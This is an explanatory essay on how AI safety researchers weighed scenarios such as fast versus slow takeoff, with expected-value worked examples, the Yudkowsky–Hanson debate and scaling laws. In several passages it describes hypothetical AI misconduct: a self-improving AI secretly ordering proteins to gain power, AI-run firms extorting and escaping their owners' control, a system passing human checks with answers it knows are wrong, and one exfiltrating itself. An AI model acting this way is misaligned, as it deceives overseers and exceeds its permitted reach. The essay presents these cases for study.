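# AI Safety Priorities and the Scenarios They Underweighted

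## What it means to underweight a scenario

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders and organisations, dating from about 2000, whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members work in nonprofit institutes, universities, government bodies and AI companies' safety teams, and they disagree about which catastrophe to expect. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, links to separate pages on loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, great-power war and catastrophic misuse. Someone who takes up one of these problems will mostly not work on the others.

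Money is less of a constraint than it was. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. But it also describes staff time as its main constraint, and time that a grantmaker or researcher spends on one possible future can't be spent on the others.

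A scenario here is a description of how AI development could go, definite enough for someone to put a probability on it. The choice of which scenarios to plan for matters because work that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Many scenarios differ in their timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing all AI research. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, by 2035 and by 2045. Outreach to high-school students looks much less valuable in the 2027 scenario than in the later two, because the students will not have started work by then. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable in the 2027 scenario. Some work carries over, since people who prepare for 2027 also build a research community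 that could turn to other problems later.

To underweight a scenario is to give it less money, staff and attention than the evidence available at the time justified. Critics, including some within the AI safety community, say the community prepared for the wrong things. They point to four developments: AI advanced gradually through language models, governments restricted access to computing power (chiefly through export controls on advanced chips), governments involved themselves in AI more broadly than expected, and people misused AI systems.

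### The futures in dispute

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers writing in 2014, called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months and slow if it took years or decades. They argued for aiming safety research at fast takeoff because little other work would get done in that scenario. Others measure speed by economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes a definition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow takeoff" would be an upheaval, with growth that is extremely rapid by historical standards. Economic growth could also lag behind AI progress for a while if AI advanced quickly inside laboratories but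 its products spread slowly.

Progress is continuous when each system follows one that was slightly worse and already useful. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines a discontinuous takeoff as one much faster than extrapolating past trends would have predicted. A takeoff can therefore be both fast and continuous if the trend was already steep.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that matches very skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan assumes what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general ability will not jump far if inputs such as computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually. If that holds, developers can test safety methods on present systems and find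 the flaws as abilities grow. If AI instead went in one step from chatbots to making all human labour obsolete, Shah and colleagues think it very likely that they would have missed some major problem.

However, they set no limit on how fast progress can happen in calendar time. AI could take over AI research and produce better AI, which would do the research faster still, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of ordinary research in one year, every small step would still happen, but people would have a tenth of the time to react to it.

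Scenarios also differ in who intends harm. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a hacker gets its help to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though it has information showing that they are wrong. The two can also combine, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help copy it off its developer's computers.

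They can also conflict. An AI that faithfully carries out its user's wishes is more useful to a user who wants to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment need not have this effect in principle. Researchers estimate how much an AI model would help such a user by measuring uplift, the difference between how well people perform a task with the model and without it. The comparison group in an uplift study might, for instance, have the internet but no AI, according to the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

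Compute means the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. Compute governance is the attempt to influence AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute.

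### Probability, leverage and weight

The probability of a scenario is how likely it is to happen. Its leverage is how much good a unit of work, such as one researcher's year, would do if that scenario happened. Its weight is the share of money, staff and attention that people give it. Weight and probability can differ greatly, and low weight on a scenario does not show that anyone thought it unlikely.

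In a recent discussion among funders, for example, Chen (2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, which would also shrink the fortunes behind much safety funding. One commenter thought the chance was not that low. A suggestion in another comment concerned leverage rather than probability. The loss might be tolerable, because funding would be worth much less in that world.

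The next unit of work should go to the scenario where probability times leverage is highest, because that product is the good the unit can be expected to do.

Take two scenarios, only one of which can happen. Scenario A has a probability of 0.8 and a leverage of 1. Scenario B has a probability of 0.2 and a leverage of 6, perhaps because it is neglected, meaning that few others work on it or are likely to. The products are

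- A: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- B: 0.2 × 6 = 1.2

and B gets the next unit, although A is four times as likely.

The word "next" matters because returns usually fall as work accumulates. A comment on the forum post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* gives an example. If 1,000 researchers had some chance of averting a disaster, 500 would probably have much more than half that chance, so dividing the total by the number of researchers overstates what one more would add. Similarly, once enough people work on B for its leverage to drop from 6 to 4, its product is 0.8, the same as A's, and further work should go to both. The rule is therefore a reason to give B more work than its probability would suggest, but rarely all of it.

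Now suppose A happens. The unit put into B achieved nothing, and a unit put into A would have achieved 1. That alone doesn't show that choosing B was an error. A had an 80% chance of happening, but over many choices like this one, always picking B would achieve an average of 1.2, compared with 0.8 for always picking A. Someone who applies the rule correctly here will therefore look mistaken 80% of the time.

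The choice was wrong if one of the numbers was wrong by enough. If A's leverage was really 2, its product was 1.6 and the unit should have gone to A. The same is true for any leverage above 1.5. A mistaken probability can also make the choice wrong. With the original leverages, B is better only if its probability is above one in seven, so A would have been the better choice if B's true probability was 0.1. Forethought similarly cautions, in its own comparison of timelines, that a much more probable scenario can outweigh a difference in leverage.

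The example also assumes that work on B has no effect if A happens, which is often false. If each unit of work on B does 0.6 of damage in scenario A, its expected value falls from 1.2 to 1.2 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 0.72, and A is ahead. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right about alignment techniques, a calculation for misalignment work that left out misuse could contain the same error. Work on B can also help in scenario A, which widens B's lead.

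The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs, probability and leverage, are hard to estimate, leverage more so. Someone can later score a probability as a forecast, but there is almost nothing to check an estimate of leverage against when nobody did the work and the scenario may never happen. Present-day estimates are still rough. For example, a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier tripled the importance it gave to work for the years before 2029, but said its multipliers might be totally wrong.

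### Four tests for a charge of underweighting

The fact that a scenario occurred does little to prove that past priorities underweighted it, so a critic of those priorities has to show that four things are true.

1. The low weight is documented.
2. The scenario occurred.
3. Evidence available then justified more weight.
4. More work would have helped.

Documentation means budgets, staff numbers, research agendas or published arguments from the period. These can conflict, since a community might write a great deal about a scenario but pay hardly anyone to work on it, or quietly fund work that its best-known authors never mention.

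Whether a scenario counts as having occurred depends on how precisely somebody described it beforehand. Christiano's pair of doubling times is precise enough to check, but "governments will get involved" is so loose that both sides can cite the same events as support.

The justification test defines underweighting. A critic can meet it by showing, from the evidence of the time, that the scenario was more probable or had higher leverage than people thought. In the example above, nobody misjudged A's probability, so the critic would have to show that A's leverage was above 1.5 and that people could have known this at the time.

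Shah and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which developers have to research and prepare protections against severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind them. A lack of clear proof therefore cannot be a complete defence for having ignored a scenario, particularly for people who were preparing for other scenarios on no better proof. It is fairer to compare the evidence for the neglected scenario with the evidence for the one that got the work.

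The last test is how much difference the neglect made. The original priorities could have been a misjudgment and still have had little effect if nobody in a position to act would have listened, or if other people did the work anyway.

### Hindsight bias

People who already know how things turned out are especially bad at the justification test because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had participants judge the probabilities of outcomes three times in each of two scenarios. As usual, participants judged the same probabilities to be higher when they knew the outcome. When they first answered in hindsight and were then told to answer as if in foresight, their estimates came down. Asking people to take the earlier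 point of view therefore seems to reduce the bias, but it doesn't reliably remove it. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* notes that the bias appears even when experimenters explicitly ask people to ignore the right answer.

Hindsight bias has three parts, which *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats as independent: a distorted memory of one's own forecast, a sense that the event was bound to happen, and a sense of having known it all along. Memory is distorted when, for example, someone guesses that people use 30 muscles for talking, learns that the answer is 72, and later recalls having guessed something closer to 72. According to *Postdiction*, people also later overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of relations between the United States and China around the time of President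 Nixon's visit.

Medical trainers face a similar problem when they discuss trainees' decisions after a simulated emergency, having known from the start how the case would end. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* warns that trainers in this position may oversimplify cause and effect, offer unfounded explanations, and leave what really shaped the decision unexplored. A reviewer of old AI priorities could do the same by attributing every miss to leverage reasoning, when the people concerned may have had a poor forecast or few staff with the right skills.

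A scenario can easily occur even though the earlier evidence did not justify giving it more weight. If it had a 10% chance and ordinary leverage, it deserved little preparation, even if it later happened. Among ten independent scenarios, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), so a critic who works backwards from what happened will usually find a "neglected" scenario even if every forecast was sound. Still, one such surprise is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, and several are stronger evidence, though less strong than their number suggests if they share a cause.

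The bias can work for or against the people under review. A critic who feels that the rise of language models was inevitable will judge the community too harshly, while a researcher whose memory has shifted to fit the outcome will recall having expected it. Recollections from either side are therefore poor evidence, and a budget or a dated forecast is much stronger.

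## 2000 to 2015: preparing for a sudden leap by a new kind of AI

The AI safety community did much of its early arguing in public, so there are dated records of what its members expected. One of its most influential members was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expected a small group to build a new kind of program that would then improve itself from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours.

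### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *Re: AI* (1999) uses the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to build things very quickly with nanotechnology. At the time, Yudkowsky saw seed AI as a goal, and wrote that he certainly wasn't worried about one becoming humanity's nemesis.

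By 2011 he was worried, and he set out the whole sequence in a debate at the trading firm Jane Street. The transcript is in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book that collects several years of argument between him and the economist Robin Hanson. ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.) The steps were roughly these:

1. A small team, much like the general AI projects of the day, has a few deep new insights and combines them with published research.
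2. Working in private, it builds an AI just clever enough to reprogram itself.
3. Recursive self-improvement begins. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this loop an intelligence explosion.
4. The AI absorbs what it needs from the internet and works out how to design proteins. It emails its designs to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and uses the results to build technology that nobody else has.

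Yudkowsky called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build one. He thought speed would also be an advantage. A laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second and a brain at about two hundred, so he imagined software that did the brain's work a million times faster, completing a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

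Yudkowsky's deeper argument, from 2008, was that a self-rewriting AI would improve its own ability to make improvements, as well as the things it produced. Natural selection had produced more and more complicated animals, but selection itself had hardly changed. People had built up science and technology using much the same brains as the first farmers. He therefore thought that growth rates from biology or economic history were a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve. He expected the process to start only above some level of ability, because a less able AI could no more improve itself than a chimpanzee could rewrite its own brain. After that, each gain would help to produce the next.

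Expecting a sudden leap left little room for safety measures that depend on fixing things later, so the AI's goals had to be right from the start. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because the solution would fail once the AI improved enough. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI that had improved that much by force.

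Governments and computing power also had small roles in this scenario. When a member of the Jane Street audience asked about government secrecy, Yudkowsky replied that nothing happened when governments tried to develop AI, though he said this might change over the next few decades. He thought the problem needed a few excellent researchers whom nobody was pressing for a progress report, rather than "warm bodies" or "warm computers".

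### Hanson's objections

Hanson, who taught at George Mason University, argued against all this in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky between June and December 2008. Thousands of readers followed it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors for millions to develop a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade anyone to give this plan even a tiny chance. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing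 anyone. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He thought minds were similar in that their power comes mostly from their content, meaning the knowledge, routines and strategies inside them, and only a little from their general architecture. He compared a mind to a city. Someone could lay out a better-designed New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the people in it doing particular things. An AI in a basement would start with almost no content and would have to overtake a whole world of people and machines that were sharing theirs.

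In his 2011 summary, Hanson lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that powerful architectural insights had yet to be found, and replies to each.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People's mental abilities share a common IQ factor | Mating patterns, abilities that support one another or overall brain chemistry could explain this |
| Human reasoning fails in many specific ways | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost; cheaper computing will improve accuracy without a new architecture |
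| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees | Language let humans accumulate culture, which pays off only above a threshold, and chimpanzees couldn't copy it |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | They can't do simple jobs in human society either, though they seem clever enough, because most animals won't take orders |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, and no change to the brain |
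| Researchers working on general AI concentrate on architecture | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

He also had positive evidence. Research on innovation found that most of the value comes from many small advances. The three great accelerations in human history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) seemed to come from better ways of spreading innovations, and each benefited a wider group than the last. Older AI researchers said that "new" architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Doug Lenat, who wrote the program that Yudkowsky most admired, had concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of content. Most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and recent ones owed a lot to combining many small contributions.

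Yudkowsky answered that the AI projects of 2011 did not trade parts as companies in an economy do. They mostly wrote their own code, and he compared them to separate species, which cannot share genes. Hanson replied that researchers building demonstrations always work like that, and that a real industry would develop suppliers and common standards. Yudkowsky also complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the historical comparison that suits it and refuses to look at how the new thing works. In 2013 Hanson answered that history gave only a weak starting estimate, but that he still preferred concepts economists had tested on real growth to ones made up for the occasion.

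A commenter pointed out a gap in Hanson's case in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011). His arguments work better against a small team in a basement than against a large state that starts with a big share of the world's researchers and can keep secrets. The United States tested a nuclear weapon four years before the Soviet Union did, and four years could be a very long lead if AI were improving itself.

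The audience at Yudkowsky and Hanson's Jane Street debate voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky's side led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 afterwards. The main change was that 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson claimed the win but said it probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

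Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about what to do than about what was likely. Hanson said at the start that Yudkowsky might be right, that somebody should work on the possibility, and that he was fine with "a bunch of people" doing so. He disagreed with those who treated it as the main scenario. At the end he asked for more attention to other disruptive scenarios, especially whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. He thought this was the most likely way for human mental content to get into machines, and he accepted that it could cause a sudden jump, because an emulation is useless until it is nearly perfect.

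The evidence for gradual progress was available by 2011, and Hanson's remark about old methods and cheaper hardware fits the language models of the following decade quite well. But he didn't predict language models either, and someone who fully accepted his view might have spent those years preparing for brain emulations.

### Bostrom's ratio

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put the dispute into a more general form in his book *Superintelligence*. The speed of a takeoff, in his account, depends on two quantities:

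rate of increase in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Later there may be a crossover, after which the system itself supplies most of it and optimization power rises as the system becomes more intelligent.

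What happens after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. Suppose optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles at regular intervals.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is only steady, with the same amount added each year.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With recalcitrance inversely proportional to intelligence, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which in practice means that growth continues until some physical limit stops it.

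Yudkowsky had defended something like the first case in 2008, in reply to the objection that each small improvement might need exponentially more rewriting. He argued that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to human ancestors and had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. Hanson's argument is more about the numerator, the effort that goes into improvement. If improvements come from the whole world's researchers and machines, and projects share them, no single project supplies enough of that effort to pull away from the rest.

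Bostrom leaned towards a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months to years), and thought a slow one less likely. His ratio shows which two quantities people have to disagree about, but it could not settle the question, because nobody in 2014 could measure either one for a system that did not exist. Others working on AI risk disagreed with him. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, last updated in 2019) predicts a "soft takeoff" in which many parts of society adapt together to small advances.

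### Proofs about idealised agents

If designers get only one chance with a seed AI, they need to know before they switch it on that its goals will survive when it rewrites itself. At the beginning of 2013, MIRI made the mathematics of this problem its main focus. That October, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, defended the choice to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

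Yudkowsky started from the premise that any change an AI made to itself could be a critical failure. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, only about 5% of such AIs would get through 300 rewrites with their goals intact (0.99^300). He accepted that the AI could use probabilities to reason about the outside world, but he thought the part that approved changes to the AI itself had to work every time, as a valid mathematical proof does.

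He also distrusted testing. Suppose an AI is built to produce smiles, and for now it can do so only by making people happy. It could pass 10,000 tests, but once it became powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it would do that and ignore the people. Its programmers would then discover they had misunderstood it all along. Past tests are good evidence about situations like the ones tested, but superintelligence would be a new one.

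MIRI studied idealised agents because Yudkowsky wanted to solve the problem in principle first. He thought that people who could not describe a safe system even if they assumed unlimited computing power had little hope of approximating one on a real machine.

The problem was hard even in the ideal case, where a program hands control to a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only when it has its own proof of safety. The first program must then establish that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only for those statements X that it can already prove. So the program can't give general approval to a successor that reasons with the same axioms. It can approve one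 with weaker axioms, but then the axioms get weaker with every generation. One approach was to assign probabilities to statements instead of requiring strict proofs. Paul Christiano, who later argued for gradual takeoff, was writing up work of this kind in 2013.

The sceptics doubted that any of this was the right preparation. Steinhardt thought that the more complicated a system was, the less sense it made to rely on formal proof, and that an AI brittle enough to go wrong as in the smile example would probably fail in ordinary use long before it was dangerous. Amodei imagined Google building a general vision system within 10 or 20 years, using statistical methods whose inner workings nobody fully understood, and asked whether a safe AI could include it. Yudkowsky said it could, as a component, but he thought it almost impossible to take a complete AI built without regard to safety and make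 it safe afterwards. Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems needed solving, but he expected researchers to have far better tools for them once they had more advanced AI systems to experiment on.

In the same conversation, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was working instead on the very different kind of system that someone would build if safety came first, because it didn't believe such a kluge could be made safe. Its director therefore had a reasonable idea of what was coming, which makes it harder to blame MIRI's choice simply on bad forecasting.

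Yudkowsky also said he would have been much more optimistic about civilisation coping if he had expected AI disasters to increase gradually in size, so that people could plot them on a neat chart. And if companies had been gradually moving towards an AI that could work out what people would want on reflection, he would have left that problem to them.

### The argument for planning around fast takeoff

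Yudkowsky was considering neglectedness there as well as probability, since he was choosing work that he expected nobody else to do. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published the general argument on 12 August 2014 in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014).

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would probably go better. Researchers would be able to see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and might bring hundreds of times as much safety work as everyone had done before. Because a fast takeoff would bring no such help, they advised aiming present safety research at that scenario. They believed the AI safety community had already "internalised"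 this idea and sensibly acted on it.

The advice applied only to technical research. People choosing a strategic direction could not assume a fast takeoff, because their choices might change which kind of takeoff happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were less sure that the community had understood this. For example, safety researchers had argued against AI modelled on the brain because it would be hard to understand and control. But its opacity might also make it worse at improving itself, which would make a slow takeoff more likely. In that case, perhaps the researchers should have preferred it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worried that constant talk of recursive self-improvement could encourage someone to try it.

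Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, supplied the mathematics for this kind of comparison. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Returns are then logarithmic, and one more unit of work is worth less in proportion to how much work there will be in total. This gives

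value of an extra unit = probability × relevance ÷ total relevant work

where relevance is the fraction of the unit that turns out to apply to the AI that actually arrives.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave no probabilities, so take some round numbers for illustration. Fast takeoff has a 10% chance, slow takeoff has a 90% chance, and slow takeoff brings 100 times as much work. If all work is relevant, the values are

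- fast takeoff: 0.1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.1
- slow takeoff: 0.9 × 1 ÷ 100 = 0.009

The leverage ratio is 100 to 1. If each scenario is weighted by its probability times its leverage, fast takeoff gets 0.1 ÷ 0.109, or 92% of the weight, although it is nine times less likely. Even with a 1% probability, it would get about half. With leverage ratios this large, Yudkowsky's research programme would still look justified even if Hanson were right that fast takeoff is unlikely.

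Now suppose that only one in twenty pieces of fast-takeoff work fits the AI that arrives, while all the slow-takeoff work fits. The value for fast takeoff falls to 0.1 × 0.05 ÷ 1, or 0.005, and its share falls to 0.005 ÷ 0.014, or 36%. The two scenarios have equal shares when about one in eleven pieces of fast-takeoff work fits.

This second calculation assumes that the 100-to-1 ratio compares relevant work with relevant work. If all fast-takeoff work fits equally badly, the relevant total also shrinks by a factor of twenty, the two changes cancel, and the answer returns to 92%. That result is hard to believe. It arises because the logarithm makes the first small amount of relevant work almost infinitely valuable. The formula is therefore not much use when there may be hardly any relevant work, which was a real possibility in 2014.

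### Working too early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, dated 3 July 2014, a month before the takeoff essay, Ord gave a reason for heavily discounting early research, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early researchers may work on the wrong danger or the wrong part of it. Someone else might also have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

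If relevance is one in ten, fast takeoff's share in the example is 53%. But nearsightedness affects early work on slow takeoff too, and discounting both equally would leave the original shares unchanged, so the discount matters only if one kind of early work was more likely to prove irrelevant. MIRI defended its work by arguing that mathematics about ideal agents could apply to almost any powerful AI. But much of its agenda assumed a program that rewrites its own code and has to prove things about the result, and its director expected a different kind of AI to be easier to build. It seems right to discount that work more heavily than work on, say, making machine-learning systems reliable, though it's hard to say whether by a factor of two or twenty.

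Ord advised postponing most specific research. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, so there seemed to be about 25 years to prepare. In the meantime, people could check that the effort was heading in the right direction, build up skills and influence, and recruit. An hour spent building the movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He made exceptions for early research that could show whether a risk was real, or win the academic respectability that would bring in many more researchers.

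In a 2015 report, however, Cotton-Barratt compared two scenarios, one in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He argued that the early scenario was probably getting too little attention, because only people already at work could prepare for it. He suspected that embarrassment was part of the reason, since few people want to spend twenty years on a scenario that will probably look absurd afterwards.

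He asked colleagues at the institute for estimates. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that early AI would receive a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI looked about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. Under a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, extra work on late AI looked about 1.5 times as valuable.

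The individual answers varied so much that combining the lowest estimates in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, while combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion, and he hesitated to take the results at face value.

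## 2016 to 2026: language models improve step by step

Cotton-Barratt's estimates depended heavily on how well early work would apply to the AI that was eventually built. In 2016 Paul Christiano, then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, suggested that researchers work on a kind of AI they could already describe.

### Aligning AI built with known methods

Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for AI that can replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. In his proposal, dated 19 November 2016, he expected developers to use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. He did not predict language models.

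That was enough to give researchers a concrete problem. Reinforcement learning works when a computer can easily calculate the reward, such as profit, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system do what people wanted. Christiano imagined companies run entirely by software that maximises profit. While these companies are weak, the law can govern them and people will probably benefit. Once they are far more capable than their owners or the police, they might also make money through extortion or by influencing government policy, and their owners would have no ready way to stop them. Developers could all agree to hold their systems back, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

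Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance (above 10%) that people would build prosaic AGI, and he wanted it to be the largest focus of alignment research. This was partly because he guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, and early AI was much more likely to be prosaic. Suppose, to simplify, that prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and always comes early, while every other kind comes late. Multiplying each probability by the value of an hour's work gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 for prosaic AGI and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the rest, so the less likely scenario narrowly gets the next hour of work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used the same kind of reasoning to favour fast takeoff.

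He also thought that researchers would lose fairly little by not knowing the exact design. If the most likely design has a one in four chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance could make their work at most four times as efficient, because they would be right a quarter of the time by betting on that design.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible. MIRI's director had said in 2013 that machine learning was probably the quickest route to general AI, so the two sides disagreed less about how general AI would be built than about whether it could be aligned. Christiano answered that people can rarely be confident that a problem has no solution, since they would have to rule out every possible approach. He added that if this problem had none, it was important to find out, because safety would then depend on developers agreeing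 not to build such systems.

### A slightly worse system comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, an essay of 24 February 2018, Christiano took up Hanson's side of the old argument with Yudkowsky. His case has three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, and would bring almost as much economic growth and military power.
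3. Incredibly powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already changed a great deal.

He expected investors to keep the gaps between systems small. He argued that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits. Similarly, he expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it.

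The name "slow takeoff" is slightly confusing, since it means that AI changes the world sooner. Christiano expected the process to take only a few years, with researchers and policymakers trying to keep up with the changes. By his account, others in the AI safety community were planning for a world that would look much like 2018 until one project was about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff comes from this essay. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year (1.19^4 ≈ 2). At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

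Suppose output starts at 100. In a slow takeoff, it might reach 200 after four years and 400 after the fifth. In a fast takeoff, it might reach only 113 after four years and about 225 after the fifth. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the fast takeoff would also count as slow, because output more than doubles over the four-year period that ends with the fifth year.

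The best-known objection is that chimpanzees have brains a lot like human brains but nothing like a tenth of humanity's effect on the world, so in their case a slightly worse mind was nearly useless. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for useful minds. The trait that a process selects for tends to change gradually, while other traits can change very quickly as a side effect, as the ability to build technology did. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expected it to grow more steadily.

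One reader asked about differences between people. The great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was vastly better at inventing things than most people. Christiano accepted that his reply was a bit weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees. Another reader suggested that a new algorithm could suddenly cut the computation needed to solve a hard problem by a factor of a hundred. Christiano knew of no example with a large economic effect, and said his view would change a bit if there were one and a lot if there were many. He wasn't certain that takeoff would be gradual, and Astral Codex Ten puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

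### Scaling laws

Two years later, researchers at OpenAI published much better evidence that progress could be gradual. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

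For models with enough data and training, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss L depends on the number of parameters N by a power law:

L = (N_c ÷ N)^0.076, where N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

The largest model they trained had about 1.5 billion parameters. The formula gives it a loss of (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ 1.5 × 10^9)^0.076, or about 2.30. This means the model typically assigns the right next token a probability of e^−2.30, or 10%. For a model with 175 billion parameters, far beyond the range they tested, the formula gives a loss of 1.60 and a typical probability of 20%.

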